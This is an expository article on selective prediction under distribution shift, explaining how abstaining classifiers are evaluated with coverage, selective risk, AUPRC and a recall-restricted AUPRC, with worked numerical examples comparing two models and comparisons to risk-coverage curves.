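# Selective Prediction under Distribution Shift: Scoring Only the Most Confident Predictions with AUPRC@R

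## What is selective prediction, and what is distribution shift?

In selective prediction, a machine learning model may abstain, which means declining to make a prediction for some inputs. This is also called selective classification, or classification with a reject option. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays might diagnose the clear images and pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist. If the model would have been wrong more often on the declined cases than on the rest, the predictions it does make are more accurate than if it had answered every case.

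That depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Developers usually check this on data much like the training data. Once in use, the model may receive data from another hospital, another season or cases of a new disease. Distribution shift is a difference like these between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives later, and it can cancel the benefit of abstaining. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for geospatial imagery, measured the accuracy gained by abstaining on the least confident 10% of inputs. As the shift grew more severe, the gain fell to zero. Restricted AUPRC, computed from only a model's most confident predictions, is one way to measure how trustworthy those predictions remain.

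### A classifier, a score and a threshold

A selective predictor has three parts. A classifier $h$ maps an input $x$ to a label. A confidence score $g(x)$ attaches a number to each prediction, with higher numbers for more trusted ones. A threshold $\tau$ turns the number into a decision:

$$(h,g)(x)=\begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } g(x)\ge\tau\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) write it this way in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, and most recent work uses a close variant.

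Two quantities describe the result. Coverage, $\phi$, is the share of all inputs on which the model predicts. Selective risk, $R$, is the error rate among the accepted predictions. On $N$ test inputs with known labels $y_i$,

$$\phi(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau],\qquad R(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\ne y_i]\;\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau]}$$

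where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. At full coverage, selective risk is just the ordinary error rate. If the model abstains on everything, selective risk has no value. Raising the threshold can only lower coverage or leave it alone. It usually lowers the risk as well, though nothing in the formulas forces it to.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, 2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It misclassified about 6.5% of images when it had to answer every time. They then set a confidence threshold meant to keep the error rate on answered images below 1%. The network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

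Most of the ingenuity in the field goes into the score. A neural network classifier ends with one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. The common scores are:

- Maximum softmax probability: the largest of the softmax outputs.
- Logit margin: the gap between the two largest logits, taken before softmax.
- Ensemble disagreement: how much the outputs of several separately trained models differ, with more spread meaning less confidence.
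- Feature distance: how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation, with a greater distance meaning less confidence.

The simplest of these scores does surprisingly well. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which compares softmax confidence with feature distance, notes that large studies of image classifiers repeatedly find simple scores hard to beat once the classifier is good. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. At 60% coverage, maximum softmax probability left an error rate of 10%, while a score that measures how much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off left more than 20%.

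C.-K. Chow studied the reject option for character recognition in 1957. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived an optimum rejection rule for a known cost of abstaining, along with a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. For decades afterwards, most researchers added reject mechanisms to particular learning methods. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve, and named this the risk-coverage trade-off. They paid special attention to classifiers that never err on the inputs they accept. Their strategy abstains whenever two candidate rules that both fit the training data disagree about an input. With finitely many candidate rules and noise-free labels, its guaranteed coverage approaches 100% as the training set grows.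 With linear classifiers, some distributions can force any learner that never errs on accepted inputs to reject everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv extended selective classification to deep networks with a procedure that picks a threshold and bounds the risk. On ImageNet they guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that the true label would be missing from the network's five best guesses for at most 2% of accepted images, at almost 60% coverage. The guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the data used to set the threshold.

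### Precision, recall and two areas

Selective risk counts every error the same. Often the interest lies in one class, and then precision and recall say more. Take ten chest X-rays, four of them from patients with pneumonia. A detector ranks the images by how strongly each suggests pneumonia and flags the top five:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 4 |

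Precision is the share of flagged images that are positive, here 3/5 or 60%. Recall is the share of all positives that the detector flagged, 3/4 or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of all negatives that it flagged, 2/6 or 33%.

A different cut-off gives a different table. Plotting precision against recall over all cut-offs gives the precision-recall curve, and AUPRC is the area under it. The usual estimate, average precision, averages the precision at the rank of each positive. If the pneumonia cases hold ranks 1, 2, 5 and 8, the precisions there are 1/1, 2/2, 3/5 and 4/8, so the average is 0.775. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative. The ten images form 24 such pairs, and the detector orders 18 of them correctly, so AUROC is 0.75.

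If the pneumonia cases instead hold ranks 1, 3, 4 and 8, the confusion table for the top five is the same and AUROC is still 0.75. Average precision drops to 0.73 because a healthy patient is now ranked second. AUPRC is more sensitive than AUROC to mistakes near the top of the list, which is the part a cautious system acts on.

The drawback of this sensitivity is that an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a positive and the prevalence, which is the share of positives in the data. A random ranking has an AUROC of about 0.5 on any dataset, but its AUPRC is about equal to the prevalence. In selective prediction, a positive can be a member of a target class, like pneumonia, or a correct prediction. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, computed AUPRC for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a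 5% error rate, using maximum softmax probability as the score. With correct predictions as the positives, AUPRC was 100% after rounding, against 95% for a random ranking. With errors as the positives, it was 43%, against 5% for a random ranking. AUROC was 93% in both cases.

### Three kinds of shift

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector in August, when 0.1% of the patients in its data have the disease. Here $p$ is the distribution of the training data, $q$ is the distribution of the data the detector is used on, $x$ is the image, and $y$ is the diagnosis.

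Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, $q(x)\ne p(x)$, but the probability of each label given an image stays the same, $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$. For example, the clinic might buy a new scanner that produces darker images. A given image still has the same probability of showing pneumonia, but the detector was trained on few images that dark.

Under label shift, the mix of diagnoses changes but each diagnosis looks the same as before, so $q(y)\ne p(y)$ while $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, treats "prior probability shift" and "prevalence shift" as other names for it. In the clinic's case, the detector suddenly flags 5% of patients in January. Label shift is a natural assumption here because the disease causes the appearance of the image. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker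 and Glocker (2020) call predicting a cause from its effect an anticausal task.

Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift a fixed classifier's outputs keep the same distribution within each true class. Recall and the false positive rate at any given threshold therefore stay the same, but precision changes with prevalence. For example, a detector might catch 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flag 1% of other patients. Among 100,000 patients at a prevalence of 0.1%, it flags 90 people with pneumonia and 999 without it, for a precision of 8%. At a prevalence of 5%, the same detector flags 4,500 people with pneumonia and 950 without it, for a precision of 83%.

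Unlabelled data alone cannot show which of the two assumptions holds, but the difference affects how to interpret the detector's probabilities. If only covariate shift occurred between August and January, the probabilities are as valid as they were in August. If label shift occurred, they rest on an outdated base rate and are too low for uncertain cases, which is why Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate in their example exceeds 5%. In their simpler example, a cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but becomes much stronger evidence during an epidemic, so $p(y\mid x)$ changes and covariate shift is the wrong model.

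Inputs from unknown classes are a harder problem. Suppose the detector can answer only "no pneumonia" or "bacterial pneumonia", and in 2020 it is given a patient with COVID-19 pneumonia. Neither label fits, so the detector can avoid an error only by abstaining. Lipton and colleagues' correction for label shift does not help, because it requires training examples of every class that appears later.

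Papers use the names for types of shift differently, which can confuse readers. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) uses "label-shifted" for inputs from unknown classes, while Lipton and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in prevalence. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* gives the COVID-19 case as an example of "concept shift", a change in the relation between image and label.

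Real shifts usually combine more than one of the three kinds. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* describes chest radiography as sensitive to differences in site, image acquisition, prevalence and annotation, and a move to a new hospital can change all of these at once. Some shifts fit none of the three kinds. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cut the number of video frames to a third, which left less evidence for any answer. The confidence of the tested model, Google's Gemini, changed only modestly.

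A selective predictor should abstain when its own answer would be wrong, not whenever an input looks unfamiliar. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, argue that abstaining on every unfamiliar input is too conservative, because question-answering models answer a fair share of unfamiliar questions correctly. In the clinic, too, a dark image from the new scanner may be perfectly readable.

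### Ranking and calibration

People often say that a model has "good confidence estimates" without saying which of two properties they mean. One is calibration. A score $s$ between 0 and 1 is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions with score $t$, exactly a fraction $t$ are correct:

$$\Pr(\text{prediction correct}\mid s(X)=t)=t\quad\text{for every } t$$

The other is ranking quality, the degree to which correct predictions score higher than incorrect ones. Selective prediction depends on this ranking. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best policy accepts inputs in order of increasing expected loss, up to a cut-off, whether the designer penalizes abstaining, caps the selective risk or sets a minimum coverage. Any score that preserves this order works, whatever its numerical values.

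A model can rank well even if it is poorly calibrated. Squaring every confidence score ruins the calibration of a well-calibrated model but doesn't change the order of the scores, so the model can still achieve the same pairs of coverage and risk. In a less artificial example, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. But it was usually even more confident on real digits, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%.

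A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated while its scores are useless for abstention. If it is right on 90% of inputs and reports a confidence of 0.9 every time, its scores give no reason to decline one input before another. With a perfect ranking, the same classifier could answer 90% of inputs without error. Histogram binning, a calibration method that replaces all the scores in an interval with one value, moves a model closer to having identical scores for every input. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selective classification because the choice among tied inputs becomes effectively random.

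They also tested temperature scaling, the most widely used method for improving calibration, which divides every logit by a constant $T$. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, it clearly improved calibration and left selective performance largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the predictions, helped most. Temperature scaling can also reorder inputs a little when there are more than two classes. For example, inputs with logits (2, 0, 0) and (1.2, 0, −10) have maximum softmax probabilities of 0.79 and 0.77, but with $T=2$ these become 0.58 and 0.64, so the second input now ranks higher. Dividing all the logits by 2 halves every logit margin, so a ranking by margin stays the same. Liang and colleagues prefer margin-based scores partly because softmax scores are sensitive to scale in this way.

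Calibration errors still affect ranking when they are larger for some inputs than for others. Kamath and colleagues found that their question-answering model was overconfident on questions from unfamiliar sources relative to familiar ones. If a score of 0.8 means 80% accuracy on familiar questions but 50% on unfamiliar ones, ranking a mix of both by score will place many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions above right answers to familiar ones. If the overconfidence were the same function of the score for all questions, it would not change the ranking.

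## What is AUPRC restricted to the most confident predictions, and how is it computed?

AUPRC averages precision over the whole range of recall, from the most confident positive on the list to the least confident. A system that abstains often never acts on the lower part of that list, and restricted AUPRC leaves it out. The measure averages precision only up to a chosen recall limit, $\rho$:

$$\text{AUPRC@}\rho=\frac{1}{\rho}\int_0^{\rho}p(r)\,dr$$

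Here $p(r)$ is the precision at recall $r$. At $\rho=1$ the metric is ordinary AUPRC. At $\rho=0.25$ it covers only the top of the list, down to where a quarter of all positives have been found. Dividing by $\rho$ turns the area into an average of $p(r)$, so a ranking with no negatives in that part of the list scores 1.

Geneticists care about this end of the curve because a laboratory can test only a handful of candidate genes. Guan, Ackert-Bicknell and colleagues (2010), in *Functional Genomics Complements Quantitative Genetics in Identifying Disease-Gene Associations*, ranked mouse genes by how likely each was to affect a given trait, and reported precision at 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% recall alongside AUPRC. Over 30 broad traits, their method's median AUPRC was about 1.8 times that of an older method. The gap was wider at 10% recall, where precision was 40% against 15%. *Extensive evaluation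 of the generalized relevance network approach*, which tests methods for inferring which genes regulate which, reports "AUPRC-0.2", the area up to a recall of 0.2, on the grounds that the links a method proposes should be true, even if it misses many others.

The label AUPRC@R has no standard definition. Papers that report areas under precision-recall curves differ in what they count as a positive, how they draw the curve between its points, and which end they cut off. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) note in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* that researchers often compute the area only above some level of recall, either because the task requires high recall, as in predicting breast cancer risk, or because precision at low recall is noisy. Restricted AUPRC instead keeps the low-recall end of the curve, including its noise.

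### The procedure

Computing the score takes a test set with known labels and five steps:

1. Sort the predictions by confidence score, highest first.
2. Count the positives in the whole test set, $P$, and multiply by the recall limit to get $K=\rho P$, the number of positives to find.
3. Walk down the list. At each positive, record the precision so far, which is the number of positives found divided by the number of predictions passed.
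4. Stop at the $K$-th positive.
5. Average the recorded precisions.

If $n_k$ is the rank of the $k$-th positive, the result is

$$\text{AUPRC@}\rho=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{k}{n_k}$$

This is average precision, cut short at the $K$-th positive.

A wrong prediction ranked below the $K$-th positive has no effect on the score, but the positives ranked there still matter because they count toward $P$, and $K$ depends on $P$. Computing the score therefore requires labels for the whole test set, whereas measuring accuracy on the most confident 10% of inputs requires labels for only that 10%.

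When $K = \rho P$ isn't a whole number, the last positive gets a fractional weight. For example, if $P=12$ and $\rho=0.3$, then $K$ is 3.6, so the first three precisions count fully, the fourth is weighted by 0.6, and the sum is divided by 3.6. Rounding $K$ is simpler but gives a slightly different score.

### A worked example

Two models each make 20 predictions, and each gets 12 right. Model A's four most confident predictions are correct, and the rest alternate between wrong and correct, starting with a wrong one at rank 5. Model B's most confident prediction is wrong, the next twelve are correct, and the last seven are wrong. A positive is a correct prediction.

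| Correct predictions found | Recall | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 12/13 = 0.92 |

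At $\rho=0.25$ the walk stops at the third correct prediction. Model A scores 1.00 and model B scores (0.50 + 0.67 + 0.75)/3 = 0.64. Over the full curve, which averages all twelve precisions, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.82. B also has the lower selective risk when averaged over all coverages.

Each score suits a different need. To get all twelve correct predictions, a user has to accept 13 predictions from model B, including one error, or all 20 from model A, including eight errors. But a user who wants only a few predictions, and wants them to be correct, does better with model A.

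B's early mistake lowers only the first few of the twelve terms, so it has little effect on the full-curve average. Early precision also stays in the average however high the limit is. B is more precise at every recall from 0.5 upwards, but A still has the higher score at a limit of 10/12, by 0.82 to 0.80, and B overtakes it only at 11/12. A restricted AUPRC with a high limit is therefore a poor measure of precision at that limit.

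Because it is an average, the score is also very sensitive to where an error falls. At $\rho=0.25$, B scores 0.64 if its first wrong prediction is at rank 1, 0.81 at rank 2, 0.92 at rank 3, and 1.00 at rank 4, behind three correct predictions. Precision at a recall of exactly 0.25 would be 0.75 in the first three cases, since B has made three correct predictions and one wrong one by then, regardless of order. *Algorithmic Foundations of Empirical X-risk Minimization* (Yang, 2022) lists precision at a certain recall level among measures of "performance at the top", and some readers may take the "@R" in AUPRC@R to mean that.

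### What counts as a positive

In the example, a positive was a correct prediction. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) uses this convention for models that label every pixel of an image with the kind of object it shows. A true positive is a pixel that the model labels correctly and marks as certain. Precision is the share of certain pixels that are correctly labelled, which is one minus the selective risk. Recall is the share of correctly labelled pixels that the model marks as certain.

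The other main convention defines a positive as a member of a target class, such as a patient with pneumonia or a gene that affects a trait. The list then runs from the inputs most likely to belong to the class to the least likely. Guan and colleagues rank genes this way.

With two classes, the conventions are easy to confuse because both can use the same model output. Suppose a detector gives a patient a 2% probability of pneumonia, and the patient turns out to have it. If positives are correct predictions, the detector was 98% confident in "no pneumonia", so this is an error near the top of the list and it lowers the score. If positives are pneumonia cases, the patient sits near the bottom of the list, far below the point where the walk stops, and affects the score only by raising $P$ by one. Because the target-class convention scores only confident positive calls, a detector could confidently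 clear many sick patients and still get a restricted AUPRC of 1.00.

The conventions also differ in how far down the list a given limit reaches. The number of pneumonia cases in a test set is the same for every detector, so each has to find the same number of cases at $\rho=0.25$. The number of correct predictions depends on the model, so a more accurate model has to supply more of them at the same limit. At $\rho=0.25$, a classifier that gets 16 of 20 inputs right has to supply four correct predictions, while models A and B have to supply three. Over the full curve, an AUPRC that counts correct predictions as positives mixes overall accuracy with ranking quality, because a model with fewer errors has fewer chances to misplace one.

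Research on model uncertainty also uses AUPRC in two other ways. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compare 46 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty about its answers. They sort answers from most to least uncertain and count errors as positives, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did in one of their two calculations. Adding a recall limit to that list would keep the model's least confident answers, whereas selective prediction keeps the most confident ones. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) counts inputs from the training distribution as positives. A high score there means that the model can distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, not right answers from wrong ones.

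### Similar measures

Some papers report AUPRC after abstention, which is easy to mistake for restricted AUPRC. *Calibrated Abstention for Reliable TCR–pMHC Binding Prediction under Epitope Shift* (2026) predicts which T-cell receptors, the molecules immune cells use to recognise threats, bind to which protein fragments. Abstaining on the 20% most uncertain predictions cut the error rate from 18.7% to 10.9% and raised AUPRC from 0.472 to 0.571. AUPRC after abstention is the ordinary AUPRC of the items that remain once the rejected ones are removed. Its recall has only the remaining positives in the denominator and still runs to 1, so every accepted positive counts, including the least confident.

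Suppose models A and B each abstain on their four least confident predictions. Model B drops four wrong predictions, which is the best it could do, but its AUPRC stays at 0.82 because errors ranked below the last positive don't affect AUPRC. Model A drops two correct predictions and two wrong ones, and its AUPRC rises from 0.79 to 0.82. Model B is now right on 75% of its accepted predictions, and model A on only 62.5%. A rise in AUPRC after abstention is therefore weak evidence that a model abstained on the right inputs. For the receptor model, the fall in the error rate is much better evidence.

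Precision-reject curves have the share of rejected inputs on their horizontal axis, instead of recall. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves* (Fischer and Wollstadt, 2023) starts from the older accuracy-reject curve, which plots accuracy on accepted inputs against the share rejected, and replaces accuracy with precision for a target class. The point at 75%, for example, gives the model's precision on the remaining 25% of inputs. Restricted AUPRC does not fix the share of inputs. At $\rho=0.25$, model A stops after three predictions (15% coverage) and model B after four (20%). If both models instead reject 75% of inputs, each makes five predictions and gets four right, so their accuracy-reject curves meet at 0.80. Their restricted AUPRC differs by 0.36, even though it is computed at almost the same depth in the list.

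Fischer and Wollstadt also define a recall-reject curve, which computes recall over only the positives that the model accepts, rather than all positives. If a detector accepts one of four pneumonia patients and flags that patient correctly, its recall on this curve is 100%. In restricted AUPRC, its recall would be 25%, because the three declined patients still count as positives.

Their experiments show why the class matters. One dataset had urine measurements from 147 patients with adrenal tumours, about 31% of which were malignant. As the confidence threshold rose, accuracy among the accepted cases went up while precision and recall went down. Someone looking only at accuracy would have chosen a strict threshold and gotten less trustworthy positive predictions. An AUPRC with correct predictions as positives has the same problem, because it doesn't separate the classes either.

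The closest parallel to restricted AUPRC is partial AUROC, which is the area under the ROC curve over a fixed range of false positive rates, divided by the width of that range. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) gives an example in which one scoring function has the higher full area and another has the higher area between false positive rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The same reversal happened with models A and B. However, a limit on the false positive rate means going down the ranking until a set number of false positives, whereas a recall limit means going down until a set number of true positives, $K$. With a recall limit, a poor model passes many errors before its $K$-th positive, and all of them lower its score.

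Agnimo and colleagues report another measure, the prediction-rejection ratio. They plot the average quality of the retained answers at every rejection rate and take the area by which the model's curve exceeds the curve for random rejection. They then divide this by the corresponding area for a perfect ordering, so the ratio is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. Like the full AUPRC, it covers the whole list of predictions.

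### Choices that change the number

A precision-recall curve from real data is only a set of points, and software has to fill in the gaps between them. Average precision uses steps, holding each recorded precision constant back to the previous positive. *Improved gene regulatory network inference from single cell data with dropout augmentation* writes this as a sum of precision times the increase in recall, without interpolation. The trapezoid rule joins the points with straight lines. According to Boyd and colleagues, Davis and Goadrich worked out the correct path in 2006. The numbers of true and false positives should each increase linearly between two points, and the path is curved because precision depends on their ratio.

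For model A at $\rho=0.25$, all of these methods give 1.00 if the curve starts at a precision of 1. For model B they don't agree:

| Method | Model B at $\rho=0.25$ |
|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.64 |
| Trapezoids, curve starting at precision 0 | 0.51 |
| Trapezoids, curve starting at precision 1 | 0.68 |
| Davis and Goadrich's curved path | 0.54 |

After B's first error, the curved path has precision $t/(t+1)$ at $t$ correct predictions. From $t=0$ to $t=3$, this precision averages $1-\ln(4)/3$, or 0.54.

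The Alan Turing Institute's *Area Under Precision-Recall Curve* warns that implementations use different interpolation methods, which may give slightly different scores for the same model. On a short stretch of the curve with few positives, the differences are more than slight. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) states the problem more strongly in its title.

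When a model accepts nothing, recall is 0 and precision is 0/0, which is undefined. Schrynemackers, Küffner and Geurts (2013), in *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods*, explain that if the top prediction is a positive, the first real point has a recall of $1/P$, where $P$ is the number of positives, and a precision of 1. Otherwise, the first point is (0, 0). Some programs add an artificial point at recall 0 and precision 1 so that every curve spans the full range of recall. For one short ranking, Schrynemackers and colleagues got an area of 0.81 with the artificial point. Without it, they got 0.56, or 0.75 after rescaling to account for the missing part of the recall range.

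A recall limit makes this worse. The missing strip has a width of $1/P$, which for model A is a twelfth of the full curve but a third of the curve up to $\rho=0.25$. Without the artificial point or any rescaling, A would score 0.67 despite having perfect precision up to that limit. Average precision avoids the problem because its first step starts at a recall of zero.

Neural networks often give many inputs the same top score. In single-precision arithmetic, maximum softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit exceeds the others by about 17. Ranking by logit margin avoids most of these ties. If ties remain, the formula in *metric AUPRC*, from the documentation for the machine-learning library XCurve, counts tied items together, so each positive among them gets the precision at the end of the group.

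Suppose model B had given its first four predictions, one wrong and three correct, the same score. Counting them together gives 0.75 at $\rho=0.25$. A program that keeps them in the order of the data file could give anything from 0.64 to 1.00, depending on where the wrong one falls. Breaking the tie at random gives 0.84 on average. This is higher than 0.75 because precision is averaged only at the positions of correct predictions, immediately after each one is counted. The same effect raises the score of a model whose confidence scores are uninformative. A random ordering of these 20 predictions averages 0.72 at $\rho=0.25$, even though only 60% of them are correct. Model B's 0.64 is below that average.

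When confidences are tied, the trapezoidal rule can give a nearly perfect score to a model whose confidence carries no information. If a model gives every input the same confidence, the curve has one real point, at a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence. Agnimo and colleagues note that AUPRC then equals the prevalence, which would be 0.60 here. A program that draws a straight line to that point from the artificial one at precision 1 instead gets an area of 0.80 over the full curve and 0.95 at $\rho=0.25$.

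Unless the area is divided by $\rho$ to normalise it, a perfect ranking scores only 0.25 at $\rho=0.25$, and a reader may mistake an excellent result for a terrible one. The lowest possible score also changes with $\rho$. Boyd and colleagues prove that every ranking has an area above some minimum, which depends on the prevalence. For example, the worst ordering of eight wrong and twelve correct predictions puts all eight wrong ones first, yet its average precision over the full curve is 0.41. At $\rho=0.25$ the normalised minimum falls to 0.19, because most of the minimum area lies at high recall.

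Boyd and colleagues suggest subtracting the minimum and dividing by the difference between the maximum and the minimum, so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. This would lower model B's 0.64 to 0.55 and leave model A at 1.00. Guan and colleagues instead express their scores as multiples of what random guessing achieves, so the highest possible multiple depends on the prevalence. A perfect score is 1.7 times a baseline of 60% but 100 times a baseline of 1%.

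## How does it relate to the risk-coverage curve?

Research on selective prediction usually plots selective risk against coverage and reports the area under that curve, AURC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls AURC the field's most prevalent measure across thresholds. When a positive is a correct prediction, the risk-coverage curve and the precision-recall curve can each be computed from the other, given the model's accuracy. The areas under them still differ because they weight parts of the ranking differently, and they rank models A and B in opposite orders.

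### Converting one curve into the other

Suppose a model accepts the most confident fraction $c$ of its inputs. With correct predictions as the positives, the precision among them, $P(c)$, is one minus the selective risk:

$$P(c)=1-R(c)$$

The predictions that are both accepted and correct make up a share $c\,P(c)$ of all inputs. Correct predictions as a whole make up a share $a$, the accuracy at full coverage. Recall is the ratio of the two:

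$$r=\frac{c\,P(c)}{a}$$

After eight predictions, for example, model A has a coverage of 0.4 and a precision of 0.75. Its accuracy is 0.6, so its recall is 0.4 × 0.75 / 0.6 = 0.5.

The precision-recall curve is therefore the risk-coverage curve flipped upside down, with each point moved sideways from $c$ to $r$. This stretches some parts of the horizontal axis and shrinks others, because recall grows fastest where every prediction is correct and doesn't grow where every prediction is wrong. Model B's last seven predictions, which are all wrong, take up 35% of the width of its risk-coverage curve but form a vertical drop at a recall of 1 on its precision-recall curve.

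Solving for $c$ gives the coverage at which restricted AUPRC stops:

$$c_\rho=\frac{\rho\,a}{P(c_\rho)}$$

At $\rho=0.25$, model A has a precision of 1 and model B has a precision of 0.75, so they stop at 15% and 20% coverage. If a ranking carries no information, precision stays near $a$ and scoring stops at a coverage of about $\rho$. With a recall limit of 0.25, any useful ranking for a model with 60% accuracy therefore stops between 15% and 25% coverage. With 90% accuracy, the range is 22.5% to 25%.

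If a positive is a member of a target class, the prevalence $\pi$ takes the place of the accuracy, and the relation is

$$c=\frac{r\,\pi}{P}$$

The pneumonia detector from earlier had a recall of 90% and a precision of 83% at a prevalence of 5%. The formula gives $c$ = 5.45%, which matches the 5,450 people it flagged out of 100,000. This $c$ is only the share of inputs the detector flags. Rescaling can't turn this curve into the detector's risk-coverage curve, whose ranking also includes the patients it confidently clears.

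### How each area weights the curve

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed AURC as a way to grade confidence scores, at a time when researchers had no agreed measure. If $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident predictions, then

$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k\approx\int_0^1R(c)\,dc$$

Franc and colleagues interpret the area under the risk-coverage curve as the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. Similarly, restricted AUPRC is the expected precision when someone picks the target recall uniformly at random between 0 and $\rho$.

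To compare the two on the same axis, let $q(c)$ be the local accuracy at coverage $c$, meaning the accuracy of the predictions that the model would accept next if it lowered its threshold slightly. A small step $dc$ in coverage raises recall by $q(c)\,dc/a$, so

$$\text{AUPRC}=\frac{1}{a}\int_0^1P(c)\,q(c)\,dc,\qquad 1-\text{AURC}=\int_0^1P(c)\,dc$$

$$\text{AUPRC@}\rho=\frac{1}{\rho a}\int_0^{c_\rho}P(c)\,q(c)\,dc$$

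AURC weights every coverage equally. AUPRC weights the precision at each coverage by the local accuracy, and restricted AUPRC does the same but only up to $c_\rho$. Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, give the full-curve version for diagnostic tests, with disease prevalence in place of $a$.

In a finite test set, the local accuracy is 1 at each correct prediction and 0 at each wrong one. AURC is the average selective risk over all 20 positions in the list. One minus AUPRC is the average over only the 12 positions with correct predictions, and one minus AUPRC@0.25 is the average over the first three of those.

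AURC, where lower is better, is 0.269 for model A and 0.258 for model B, so B is slightly better. At $\rho=0.25$, however, A has the higher restricted AUPRC, 1.00 to 0.64. The rankings differ because the risk-coverage curves cross. A has the lower risk up to 20% coverage, the two tie at 25% and 30%, and B has the lower risk from 35% until they meet again at full coverage. *Resolving power* (2023) describes the same pattern for the full areas, where AUROC and AUPRC can disagree only when the two models' curves cross.

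Even without a limit, AUPRC gives more weight to the confident end of the list, because local accuracy is usually highest there. Su and colleagues analyze a simplified test whose precision stays at $\beta$ at first and then drops. They rescale average precision and AUROC so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1, and find that average precision is then roughly $\beta$ times AUROC. So if two tests have the same AUROC, the one that starts out more precise has the higher average precision. They regard this as an advantage over partial AUROC, which needs a subjective cut-off chosen in advance. $\rho$ is also a subjective choice made in advance. But the extra weight on confident predictions is mild enough that full AUPRC still ranks model B above model A.

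### Excess AURC

A model that is wrong on 40% of inputs cannot have an AURC of zero, because even a perfect ranking has to accept the errors eventually. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the AURC that the same classifier would get with a perfect ranking, and call the difference excess AURC. With a perfect ranking, risk stays at zero until coverage reaches the accuracy, then climbs to the overall error rate $e$. The area under that curve is approximately

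$$\text{AURC}^*\approx e+(1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

One example is a CIFAR-100 classifier with an error rate of about 29%. Abstaining on the less confident half of the images cut its error rate to about 6%. If it had ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, it would have made no errors up to 71% coverage, and the area under its risk-coverage curve would have been 0.048.

Models A and B have the same accuracy, so we subtract the same amount from both. The exact sum is 0.103, a little above the approximation because there are only 20 predictions. Subtracting it leaves an excess of 0.165 for A and 0.155 for B.

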